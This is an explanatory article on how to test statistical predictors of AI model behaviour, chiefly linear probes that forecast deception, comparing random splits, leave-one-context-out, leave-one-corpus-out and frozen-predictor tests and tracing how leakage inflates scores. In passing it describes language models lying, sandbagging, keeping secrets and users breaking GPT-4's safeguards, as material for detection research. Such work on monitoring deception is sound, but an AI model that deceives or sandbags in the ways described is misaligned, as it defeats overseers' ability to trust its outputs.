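# Testing predictors of AI behaviour: leaving out one context versus fitting on a separate corpus

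## What does it mean to predict a model's behaviour, and what is held out in the test?

A behaviour predictor is a small statistical model that forecasts what a larger AI model, called the target model, will do in a given situation. In current work, the target model is nearly always a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The predictor might forecast whether the target model will solve a maths problem, refuse a request, give the same answer on a second run, or deceive the person it is talking to. Researchers test the predictor on held-out cases, which are cases they did not use to fit it, and the meaning of the score depends on which cases they held out.

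### Why forecast behaviour at all

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan observes that a deployed model faces a much wider range of requests than evaluators can try in the lab, and that users broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 shortly after its release. He therefore proposes "prediction evaluations", in which a developer sees a model's results on an initial set of evaluations and forecasts its results on a separate set without running them. A judge then grades the forecasts. In his example, a regulator builds the second set, describes it to the developer in detail, and asks for a yes or no on each task. A score close to 50% shows that the developer poorly understands how its own test results carry over, and the regulator may ask for more evaluations, impose monitoring or block deployment.

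Chan is unsure that the exercise is worth the effort. A developer in doubt could run more evaluations instead, and people may all forecast so badly that the grades don't distinguish between them. He also leaves open how to choose the initial and test evaluations. For predictors that a computer fits to data, most of the other questions depend on that choice.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) argue that trust in a model rests on being able to forecast what it will do with new inputs. Forecasts also have a practical use, since a forecast for a single input can help decide whether the system should abstain, raise a flag or pass the case to a human. Running the model ten times on that input is an alternative, but it takes ten times as much computation as a single run, which may already be long. An average score can't replace a forecast for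 a single input either. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scores 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. Nobody can work out from that figure whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be easy.

### The pipeline, on one example

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate the steps. A team wants to know in advance whether a chat model will deceive its user.

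The team first writes ten contexts, which are scenarios that each yield many related items. In one, the model sells a used car with a known fault; in another, it reports to a supervisor on a task it has botched; in a third, it plays a bluffing game. The team varies the names, sums and wording to turn each scenario into 100 items, making 1,000 in all. The ten contexts form a single corpus because one team wrote them all from shared templates and under one labelling rule. Real collections have a similar structure. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses ten datasets of honest and dishonest samples, which range from role-play to lying under pressure and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

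The team next collects the features, the information that the predictor may use. It feeds each prompt to the target model and, before the model writes the first word of its answer, records the activations, which are the few thousand numbers that the network computes at one of its layers for the last token of the prompt. A probe that reads activations while the model is already writing the lie detects deception but does not forecast it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes a forecasting example, in which probes read activations just before the target model starts to reason, then predict whether it will emit a certain marker. Zhou and colleagues instead describe each question by 19 numbers, most of them ratings of how much of some ability or field of knowledge the question demands.

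To label behaviour, the team lets the model answer and records whether it deceived. This requires a rule for what counts as deception, which is rarely obvious. For example, one test set in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses models that have learned a user's gender and are instructed to keep it secret. A response counts as a lie if the model denies knowing the gender but shows in parallel tests that it knows. A label can be a yes or no from one run, or a rate over many runs. The base rate is the share of items in which the behaviour occurs.

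The predictor in the example is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high on the items where the model deceived and low on the others. Fitting does not change the target model.

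Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built this same pipeline to predict success on maths and coding questions. They estimated each question's success rate from 50 runs of the smaller models and 5 runs of the larger one, and fitted linear probes to activations from before the answer. They chose the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty on large weights by testing the options on held-back parts of the training data. Such tuning is part of making the predictor, just as fitting the weights is.

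### Scores, and what chance looks like on each

The usual score for yes/no labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive item gets a higher forecast than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose the probe gives three deceptive items forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest items 0.5 and 0.2. The deceptive item has the higher forecast in five of the six possible deceptive-honest pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties count as half, so a probe that gives every item the same forecast scores 0.5, which is chance. A score of 0 means that every positive item got a lower forecast than every negative one.

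Accuracy is the share of yes/no predictions that are correct. Unlike AUROC, it has no fixed baseline for a forecaster with no skill. Chan's 50% baseline applies only when yes and no are about equally common. If the target model deceives in 10 items out of 100, a forecaster who always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of 0.5.

Where the label is a rate, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the outcomes. Take four items on which the model deceives in 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% of runs, and forecasts of 30%, 20%, 50% and 60%. The forecasts have the two lowest items the wrong way round and the rest in order. With $d$ the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ the number of items, the correlation is

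$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 2}{4 \cdot 15} = 0.8$$

A perfect order scores 1, a reversed order scores −1, and random orders average 0. Levy and colleagues list random predictions at 0.000 alongside their forecasters' scores. With only four items, though, a random order has a one in six chance of scoring 0.8 or higher.

Out-of-sample R-squared asks for more than order. It compares the predictor's squared errors on held-out items with those of a dull rival that forecasts the items' average every time:

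$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The average rate in the same four items is 0.4. Forecasting that average for every item gives squared errors that add up to 0.30, while the predictor's add up to 0.08, so its R-squared is 0.73. Raising every forecast by 30 percentage points keeps the order the same and the rank correlation at 0.8, but it increases the squared errors to 0.44 and lowers R-squared to −0.47. Forecasting these items' average scores 0, and R-squared has no lower limit. A predictor that knows nothing about the held-out items and forecasts the average of its training items scores 0 or below. A negative R-squared can therefore result from forecasts that are simply too high or too low overall, whereas a negative rank correlation means that the predictor tends to rank the items in reverse order.

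### Four tests, from lenient to strict

Scoring the probe on the items used to fit it would not show how well it predicts new ones, because it has already adapted to those items. The standard remedy is cross-validation. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common form, which is to split the data repeatedly, fit on one part, score on the other, and average over the splits. The part held out in one round is called a fold. The procedure does not specify what goes into a fold, and different choices test different things. For the last two rows of the table, suppose that two other teams have each built their own deception corpus.

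| Test | Fitted on | Scored on | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of items | 800 items from all ten scenarios | the other 200, from the same ten | Does the probe work on new items in known contexts? |
| Leave-one-context-out | 900 items from nine scenarios | the 100 items of the tenth | Does it work in new contexts of the same make? |
| Leave-one-corpus-out | two of the three corpora | the third | Does a probe fitted this way work in contexts of another make? |
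| Frozen predictor, disjoint corpus | the team's own corpus, tuning included | another team's corpus, with no refitting | Does this finished probe work in contexts of another make? |

In a random split with five folds, about 80 items from each scenario are used for fitting and 20 for scoring, so the probe can do well by recognising the scenario. Suppose the target model deceives in 90% of the items in five scenarios and in 10% of the items in the other five. A probe that identifies the scenario and returns its base rate has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't tell which items within a scenario will involve deception. That is a fair result if the probe will be used only in those ten scenarios. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) use medical data to argue more generally that accuracy measured on new recordings from known patients supports claims about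 known patients. Repeating the split a hundred times makes the estimate more stable, but it still doesn't measure accuracy on new patients. Their rule is to hold out whatever will be new when the predictor is in use.

Leave-one-context-out applies that rule to scenarios. The team fits the predictor on nine scenarios, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until each of the ten has been held out once. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) applies the idea on a smaller scale, with five folds grouped by text passage so that no passage appears in both the training and test data. Holding out whole scenarios keeps a predictor from benefiting from the base rate of a familiar scenario, but nine scenarios from the same templates may still contain information about the tenth.

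The test also shows how little independent evidence the deception corpus contains. Baygin and colleagues approximate the number of independent observations in clustered data as $N/(1+(m-1)\rho)$, where $m$ is the number of items per cluster and $\rho$ measures how similar items in the same cluster are. With 1,000 items, 100 per scenario and $\rho$ at 0.6, the corpus is equivalent to about 17 independent observations. For a claim about new scenarios, the sample size is close to ten, the number of scenarios in the corpus.

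Leave-one-corpus-out applies the same rotation to whole corpora. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, uses it to test probes that flag malicious prompts. He fits on all but one of 18 datasets from separate sources, scores on the one left out, and reports results both for each dataset and pooled over all held-out items. Zhou and colleagues withhold whole tasks in one experiment and whole benchmarks in another. Since a benchmark often contains several tasks by the same makers, the two experiments illustrate the difference between a new context and a new corpus. Levy and colleagues make a similar distinction. In one test, they score a forecaster on the numerical part of FEVEROUS, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, after fitting it on the other parts. In another, they leave out FEVEROUS altogether and fit on logic puzzles and maths problems. Some of their figures for left-out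 datasets come from forecasters that they then fine-tuned on the left-out dataset for up to about 600 steps. Those figures are useful for measuring how fast a forecaster adapts, but the dataset is no longer unseen.

A frozen predictor avoids two weaknesses of every rotation. The first, which Pan and colleagues set out to address, is that ordinary cross-validation does not directly estimate the performance of the particular model someone will go on to use. Leave-one-context-out fits ten different probes, and the team will probably discard them all and publish an eleventh, fitted on all 1,000 items and never scored. The second is that a rotation uses every corpus for fitting, and the team may look at all the scores before deciding which layer to read. Baygin and colleagues count any data that influenced such a decision as development data, whatever its label.

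*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) tests frozen predictors of the activations that a model will have during its answer. All of them are trained on one corpus of chats, LMSYS, then tested without further fitting on 2,660 prompts from a second corpus and 541 from a third. The paper also forecasts behaviour, but it first refits on part of the second corpus, so the behaviour scores come from a more lenient test. *Telling FIBS* (2026) broadly follows the frozen pattern. Its probes are trained on 163,016 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehoods, then evaluated in agentic settings, where a model carries out tasks rather than only chatting.

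### Why the choice matters

Published claims are usually about new situations. A detector of malicious prompts, for example, has to catch attacks that nobody has collected yet. Fomin notes that papers in his field report AUROCs above 0.99, but on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. His own probe scores 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets are held out. One of the predictors that Zhou and colleagues tested, built on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a question's wording), scores 0.81 on random folds, 0.74 on new tasks and 0.48 on new benchmarks, where a constant guess would have done as well. Reliance on cross-validation is also common in research on the automated detection of human lies, where *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) reports that 47% of models were tested by cross-validation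 and only 24% were tested on an independent sample. A developer who reads that a probe predicts deception will think of a new scenario that the team never imagined. A random split doesn't measure how well the probe would do there, and leaving out one context does so only if the same team writes the new scenario from the same templates.

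## How can a predictor profit from the evaluation set without seeing the held-out context?

Leave-one-context-out testing fits the predictor without any items from the held-out scenario, but information about that scenario can still reach the predictor in four ways. The other scenarios may share its templates, sources or authors, and the same labelling rule may apply across the whole corpus. The team may also choose a layer, threshold, feature or sign after looking at every scenario, or scale the data or select features before splitting it.

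### Shared templates, sources and authors

The invented team's ten deception scenarios might all use the phrase "nobody will check" in the items meant to tempt the model. A probe could then learn the phrase from nine scenarios and use it to do well on the tenth. It would not have that cue in another team's scenarios, where the temptation takes a different form and the phrase never occurs.

Something close to this may have happened in a real experiment. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a linear probe on a small chat model's lies about one subject and tested it on lies about two others, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. All six transfers between subjects gave an AUROC of 1.0. But every lie prompt, whatever its subject, opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Nyoma points out that the probe may have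 learned to tell these two kinds of prompt apart. In a different experiment, which transferred a probe between model families, the mean AUROC was 0.933 when the lie format stayed the same and 0.821 when it changed too.

Shared source material has the same effect. Researchers who build detectors of faked video often leave out one dataset at a time, but several datasets make their fakes from the same real footage. Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026), in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, therefore hold out whole families of datasets that share people or real videos. Such families are easy to miss. A later audit of their grouping found that a dataset they had treated as separate shared 48 real videos, frame for frame, with a dataset in another family.

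Contexts can also share an author, which in current work is often a language model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use probes to test whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones across five types of truth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for four of the types, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have introduced subtle biases. The fifth type, ethical statements, came from an older dataset, and probes also transferred well to and from it. This is some evidence that shared authorship doesn't fully explain the transfer.

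### A labelling rule that runs through the corpus

Suppose the team uses a language model as a judge, and the judge marks every evasive answer as deceptive. In all ten scenarios, prompts that make the target model evasive then get positive labels. The probe learns to predict evasiveness and scores well on the held-out scenario because the judge mislabels evasive answers there too. Rewriting the scenarios would not help if the same judge labelled the new ones.

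*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains probes on role-playing lies and tests them on three other deception datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the responses in all four datasets. Nothing in the paper suggests that GPT-4o has the quirk described above, but this test design could not reveal the quirk if it existed.

Some labels record what the experimenter asked for instead of what the model did. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), an item counts as deceptive if the system prompt tells the model to deceive, even if the model then answers correctly. The paper puts this label contamination at 29–41%. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 on items where the model lied and 0.999 on items where it was told to deceive but answered correctly. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The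 paper concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, whether or not a lie follows. Leaving out one context would not expose this, because the instruction defines the label in every context.

A third kind of rule labels items by where they came from. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular corpus of real and fake news in which the real articles all come from one newswire and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The newswire's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma removed the name, duplicates and topic fields, and classifiers still did nearly as well. They did well even after Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights. An outlet's house style affects all of its articles, so deleting a short list of words can't remove every clue to the source.

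The negative class needs the same scrutiny. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) describes a "negative bias" in image collections: two collections may have similar pictures of cows but fill the "not a cow" category with different things. In a deception corpus, the honest items are the negative class. If they are all short factual questions, as in Nyoma's experiment, a probe can succeed by recognising that kind of question.

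### Choices made after looking at every context

Suppose a team runs leave-one-context-out on ten scenarios, testing a probe at each of 32 layers of the target model, and reports the layer with the best average score. Each fit excluded the held-out scenario, but the team used the labels of all ten scenarios to choose the layer. Held-out labels also influence the predictor when the team uses them to tune a decision threshold, drop a feature that "didn't generalise", or reverse the sign of a probe that scored below 0.5.

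The choice of layer can greatly affect how well a probe works in a new context. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the kind they had trained on. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and good in the middle layers. A researcher would need the results on negated statements to know to choose layer 15 over layer 7, because probes at both layers are nearly perfect on the training task.

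Ying and colleagues chose their layer, classifier type and method of averaging over tokens by cross-domain performance on the five truth types, and then reported cross-domain performance on those same types. The subspace-selection paper used layer 15 because an earlier study had found the highest cross-domain AUROC there. These choices may not have changed the results much, since many layers may do about equally well. But the predictors had some help from the domains that were supposed to be new to them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* makes this issue explicit by scoring each probe at the best layer for its training domain and again, after retraining, at the best layer for the test domain. The second score helps diagnose why a transfer failed, but computing it requires labels from the test domain.

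Choosing the sign is the easiest of these mistakes to make. If a probe performs at chance and the team reverses its scores in every context where its AUROC is below 0.5, the average AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.55 with 100 items per context, half of them positive. With ten items per context, it rises to about 0.65.

To avoid using the tenth scenario to choose the layer, the team sets it aside, picks the layer by holding out each of the other nine in turn, and only then scores the predictor on the tenth. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, estimates that choosing among models by their test scores inflates AUROC by about 0.04 on average across a large collection of tabular datasets.

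### Scaling and feature selection before the split

Before fitting, researchers usually standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they compute these statistics over all 1,000 items, the 100 held-out items affect the feature values used in training. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, counts this as leakage. The subspace-selection paper avoids this by computing the statistics on the training dataset and applying them unchanged to the other datasets.

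Scaling uses no labels, and its effect is usually tiny. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) compared pairs of analyses that differed only in whether they respected the split, and found that scaling changed AUROC by about 0.01 percentage points on average. Roth also found almost no effect. Both mostly split their data at random, so the held-out items came from the same distribution as the rest. A held-out scenario may have a very different mean, and we can't infer the effect of scaling there from either result. Sharma cites theoretical work in which preprocessing without labels biases the estimate in either direction.

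Selecting features is different because it uses labels. Suppose the team ranks 4,000 activations by how well each separates deceptive from honest items, keeps the best 25, and then starts the rotation. Among so many activations, some will separate the classes in the tenth scenario by chance, which makes them more likely to be selected. The selected features then appear to carry over to that scenario when it is held out. Sharma reproduced this effect by adding columns of noise to each dataset and keeping at most the best 25 features. Selecting on all the labels gave an AUROC 1.93 percentage points higher than selecting on the training labels alone.

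Replacing a category by its average label can leak labels in a similar way. A team might well give its predictor the base rate of each scenario as a feature. If it calculates those rates before the split, the features will contain information from the held-out scenario's labels. Sharma tested this with a random category that had no relation to the outcome. The inflation was 5.87 percentage points with about two items per category and 0.61 with fifty, since each item's own label has less weight in a larger average.

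### Leakage in the strict sense

A data scientist's essay, *Three Subtle Examples of Data Leakage*, defines leakage as using information in training or evaluation that would not be available in deployment. By that definition, whether something is leakage depends on what the team claims. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) makes the same point about related samples. It counts dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about a distribution with the same dependence.

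| Route | If the claim covers new scenarios by the same team | If the claim covers anyone's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Shared templates, sources, authors | True estimate | Overstatement |
| Shared labelling rule | True estimate of agreement with that rule | Overstatement |
| Layer, threshold, feature or sign chosen on all contexts | Leakage | Leakage |
| Feature selection on all labels | Leakage | Leakage |
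| Scaling on all features | Leakage, often harmless | Leakage, often harmless |

The hypothetical team will still have its templates and its judge next month, so a score that benefits from them is accurate for the scenarios it writes then, though people may not need that narrower figure. The labels of a scenario that doesn't exist yet are never available, so a choice that depended on them is leakage under either claim. The team may use the mean of a new scenario's items for scaling only if the predictor will always receive a large batch of unlabelled items from that scenario before it has to forecast.

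Leakage in the strict sense does not always affect the results. The essay describes a client's random split that let a model train on February's auctions and predict January's. Switching to a chronological split made no real difference. It did make a difference on another of the client's datasets, where sellers put up several nearly identical lots in quick succession and a random split placed them in both the training and test data.

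### What each test measures, in a simple model

A small model shows how much each test can pick up from shared templates and labels. Within a scenario, the activations of deceptive items scatter around one average point and those of honest items around another. Let $v_c$ be the arrow from the honest average to the deceptive average in context $c$ of corpus $E$, and split it into three parts:

$$v_c = \theta + \delta_E + \varepsilon_c$$

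The part $\theta$ is common to all deception. The corpus-specific signal, $\delta_E$, is common to all contexts in one corpus and comes from that corpus's templates, sources and labelling rule. The part $\varepsilon_c$ belongs to one context. Assume all the parts are independent random vectors with mean zero and expected squared lengths $t^2$, $s^2$ and $r^2$, respectively.

Computer vision researchers have used this decomposition for some time. Tommasi and colleagues test a method that writes each image collection's classifier as weights for the "visual world" plus a bias vector for that collection. The method needs several collections to separate the two. Within a single corpus, every context has the same sum $\theta + \delta_E$, so rearranging the folds cannot separate the terms.

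The predictor is simple too. It averages the arrows of the contexts it trains on and scores each new item by how far the item lies along that average. With $K$ contexts, and enough items in each to locate the arrows exactly, the fitted direction is

$$w = \theta + \delta_E + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \varepsilon_c$$

In a test context with arrow $v$, the deceptive items score higher than the honest ones by an average of $w \cdot v$, which we call the overlap. Independent arrows with mean zero have an expected dot product of zero, so only the parts that $w$ and $v$ share contribute to the expected overlap.

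In a random split of items, the test context is also one of the $K$ fitted contexts. The arrows $\theta$ and $\delta_E$ occur in both, and the context's own $\varepsilon_c$ occurs in $w$ with weight $1/K$:

$$E[w \cdot v] = t^2 + s^2 + \frac{r^2}{K}$$

In leave-one-context-out, $w$ averages the other $K-1$ contexts, and the test context's $\varepsilon_c$ is not among them:

$$E[w \cdot v] = t^2 + s^2$$

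In a disjoint corpus $D$, the test arrow is $\theta + \delta_D + \varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ belongs to the new context. It has only $\theta$ in common with $w$:

$$E[w \cdot v] = t^2$$

Leaving out a context therefore removes $r^2/K$, which is already small if there are many contexts. It doesn't change $s^2$, which does not depend on $K$. Even if the team wrote a thousand more scenarios from the same templates, the excess over a disjoint test would stay the same size.

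### The model with numbers

As an invented example, let $t^2 = 0.25$, $s^2 = 1$, $r^2 = 1$ and $K = 10$, and let items scatter around their class average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The corpus's own signal is then twice as long as the general one.

Scores within a class then have a standard deviation equal to the length of $w$. Dividing the overlap by that length gives $d$, the gap between the classes in standard deviations. If the scatter is normal, the difference between a random deceptive item's score and a random honest item's score is normal as well, with a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The probability that the difference is positive is the AUROC:

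$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The squared length of $w$ is $0.25 + 1 + 1/10 = 1.35$ on average, or $0.25 + 1 + 1/9 = 1.36$ when one context is missing.

| Test | Overlap | Length of $w$ | $d$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random item split | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| Leave-one-context-out | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
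| Disjoint corpus | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

If the team held out whole scenarios, its score would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78. Four fifths of the overlap behind the 0.78 comes from $\delta_E$, so the small drop doesn't prove that the probe generalises, though the team could easily think it does. The number of scenarios hardly matters here. Increasing it from three to a hundred brings the first two scores closer together, from 0.81 and 0.75 to 0.79 and 0.78, but leaves the third at 0.56.

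Fitting on more corpora helps because the corpus-specific arrows partly cancel. With $M$ corpora of ten contexts each, the squared length of $w$ falls to $t^2 + s^2/M + r^2/(10M)$. The expected overlap with an unseen corpus is still 0.25, but the probe's scores contain less irrelevant variation. The AUROC on the unseen corpus rises from 0.56 to 0.60 with five corpora and 0.63 with twenty. Its limit is 0.64, the score of a probe that recovers $\theta$ exactly, so under these assumptions no amount of data would bring the team to 0.78 on other people's scenarios.

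In this model, pooling the corpora gives the same result as fitting a predictor on each and averaging the weights. The choice can matter with unequal corpora and other predictors. *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Prediction* (2019), which also treats the differences between training studies as random effects, examines the degree of heterogeneity at which one strategy begins to outperform the other.

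### Signals that reverse between corpora

The overlap of $t^2$ with a disjoint corpus is an average over many pairs of corpora. For a single pair, $\delta_E$ and $\delta_D$ need not be at right angles. If they point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and can outweigh $t^2$. With the numbers above, and ignoring the smaller cross terms, it does so when the cosine of the angle between them is below −0.25. At a cosine of −0.5 the disjoint test gives an AUROC of 0.44, and at −1 it gives 0.32. The predictor then tends to rank the new items in reverse, and more test data would not change this.

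A strong reversal rarely happens by chance, so it suggests that something systematic links the two corpora. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, out of 8,192. Even in 100 dimensions, fewer than 1% of pairs of random directions have a cosine below −0.25.

Negation is the best-understood case. It concerns the truth of statements that a model reads, not the model's own behaviour, but the geometry is the same. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, collected true and false statements on six topics and made a negated copy of each by inserting "not". They describe the activation for a statement on topic $i$ as

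$$a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. True statements lie further along $t_G$ than false ones, whether or not they contain "not". Along $t_P$, the same holds for affirmative statements, but negation reverses the order. They estimated both directions repeatedly, each time leaving out one topic's affirmative and negated statements. On the left-out topic, $t_G$ had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

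Now treat the affirmative statements as one corpus and the negated ones as another. In the terms of the simple model, $t_G$ is the general part and $t_P$ the corpus-specific part, with opposite signs in the two corpora. A probe fitted on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$. Leaving out one topic at a time would show nothing wrong with it, since this direction separates true from false affirmative statements across topics. On negated statements the relevant arrow is $t_G - t_P$, and the overlap is proportional to

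$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

The probe should therefore rank negated statements in reverse wherever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. The layer-by-layer results of Poulis and colleagues fit this well. At layer 7, where their probes gave reversed rankings, $t_P$ accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 0.1. At layer 12 the shares are equal, at about 0.33, so the probe should not separate true from false negated statements in either direction. Bürger and colleagues had studied that layer and found that negated statements do not separate along the affirmative direction. In deeper layers $t_G$ dominates, and the probes work on both affirmative and negated statements.

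A labelling rule can also cause a reversal. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements defy the request and count as lies. Probes trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods. Reversing the sign of such a probe would be a mistake, because the next corpus may follow the usual convention of labelling false statements as lies. A below-chance score alone does not establish a reversal, because the way the folds are built can produce such a score even when the data contain no reversed signal.

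### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, which is false for language models. Ying and colleagues compared pairs of probes by the angle between their weights, and then by an angle that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary a lot. The plain angle accounted for 56% of the variation in cross-domain AUROC and the weighted one for 98%. Overlap is evidently the right thing to measure, provided that the measure of length accounts for the covariance of the activations. However, calculating the weighted angle requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it explains a transfer score after the fact and can't replace the test.

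The independence of separate corpora is also doubtful. The subspace-selection paper and Ying and colleagues both take role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging data from the same earlier work on deception probes. Corpora that share a source have similar corpus-specific parts, so the overlap between them includes some of $s^2$. A test on a nominally separate corpus can therefore overstate how well a predictor performs.

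The division into a general part and a corpus part may be too simple. When Ying and colleagues erased the directions that predict one type of truth, probes trained on other types still worked on their own type and on some of the others, but failed on the rest. Some directions seem to be shared by three or four domains and absent from the others. A single $s^2$ cannot represent this, and the score on a disjoint corpus will depend on which corpus is used. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, but this did not test it on a new domain.

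The model assumes many items per context, which raises both predicted scores. With 100 items per context, half of them deceptive, and unit scatter in 100 dimensions, errors in estimating the class averages lengthen $w$. This lowers the leave-one-context-out score from 0.78 to 0.74 and the disjoint-test score from 0.56 to 0.55. The model also compares items only within a context, so it omits the effect of base-rate differences between contexts on a pooled score. Finally, it omits choices made using all ten scenarios, which let the held-out $\varepsilon_c$ influence $w$ and push the leave-one-context-out score above what $t^2 + s^2$ implies.

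## How large is the inflation where it has been measured?

To measure the inflation, researchers score the same predictors under looser and stricter folds. The most informative comparisons come from outside behaviour prediction, in studies of faked video, the web pages that AI search tools cite, language learners' essays, fake news and the lifetime of code. Only the study of cited pages involves the behaviour of language models, and it treats the task as a ranking of pages. The sizes below cannot be applied to a deception probe, because the scores, data and predictors are all different. The causes of the inflation still apply, because a predictor can score higher by recognising where an item came from, whether the item is a video or a prompt.

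### Faked video: varying the folds and the scoring separately

Collins and colleagues studied how best to combine four existing detectors of faked video. Score fusion takes a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, while feature fusion fits a linear classifier to the many internal features the detectors compute. Other researchers have often reported that more elaborate methods beat simple averaging.

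A common test holds out the fake videos made with one technique in one dataset. That dataset's real videos and its other fakes stay in the training data. Under this test, feature fusion beat score fusion by 0.0257 AUROC. The gain disappeared when the researchers held out whole families of related datasets.

These two tests differ in their scoring as well as their folds. One averages the AUROC over manipulations and the other over families. The researchers therefore ran all four combinations of folds and scoring, each with four sets of detectors and three random seeds, for 12 comparisons per combination. The table gives the average gain of feature fusion over score fusion, in points, and the number of comparisons in which the gain was statistically significant.

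| Held out in each fold | AUROC averaged over families | AUROC averaged over manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| A whole family | +0.21 (0 of 12) | −0.45 (0 of 12) |
| One manipulation | +2.17 (12 of 12) | +2.57 (12 of 12) |

Changing the folds shifts the gain from feature fusion by two to three points, while changing the scoring shifts it by less than one. The apparent gain therefore comes almost entirely from the videos that stay in the training data.

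Leaving out one dataset at a time also inflated the gain. With scoring by family throughout, the gain was 3.71 points under random folds, 1.19 when one dataset was left out and 0.28 when a whole family was left out. The first two gains were significant at every seed, and the last was not significant at any. Most of the 1.19-point gain was due to related datasets in the training data.

All these figures are differences between two methods, so they don't measure how much the looser folds raised either method's own score, and a leak that helped both equally would not show up. The evidence that the true gain is zero is also weak, because with 12 families a single seed could reliably detect only gains of about two points or more. Most of the remaining 0.28 came from one seed, which gave 0.70, while the other two gave 0.03 and 0.11.

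Looser folds can understate a method's benefit rather than inflate it. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of real videos, score fusion caught 21.2 percentage points more fakes than the best single detector under family folds, but only 15.8 points more under the looser random folds.

### Cited web pages: the same queries in training and test

Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Scoring Without the Engine*, audited their own first evaluation and found a much larger effect. They work for a company whose business is making web pages more visible in AI-generated answers. Their predictors rank five web sources for a query by how prominently an answer engine (a language model that answers from sources) will cite them. The score is Spearman's rank correlation within each query, averaged over queries.

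The data contained 819 records from seven engines but only 229 different queries, 150 of which had gone to more than one engine. The first evaluation assigned records to folds at random, so the same query could be in the training data under one engine and in the test data under another. Since engines tend to favour the same sources, the training data often contained something close to the answer.

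The problem came to light through a predictor that couldn't see the query. It used only features of each source's text, such as the density of statistics, but scored 0.485, while a fixed formula built from the same kind of features scored 0.114. When the researchers put all records of a query into the same fold, the first predictor's score fell to 0.065. They also prove that a predictor that can't see the query can't be perfect if citations depend on the query. But the proof gives no figure for the maximum score, so it alone could not have ruled out 0.485.

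| Predictor | Folds over records | Folds over queries | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, source features only | 0.485 | 0.065 | 0.420 |
| Boosted trees, with word matches to the query added | 0.533 | 0.202 | 0.331 |
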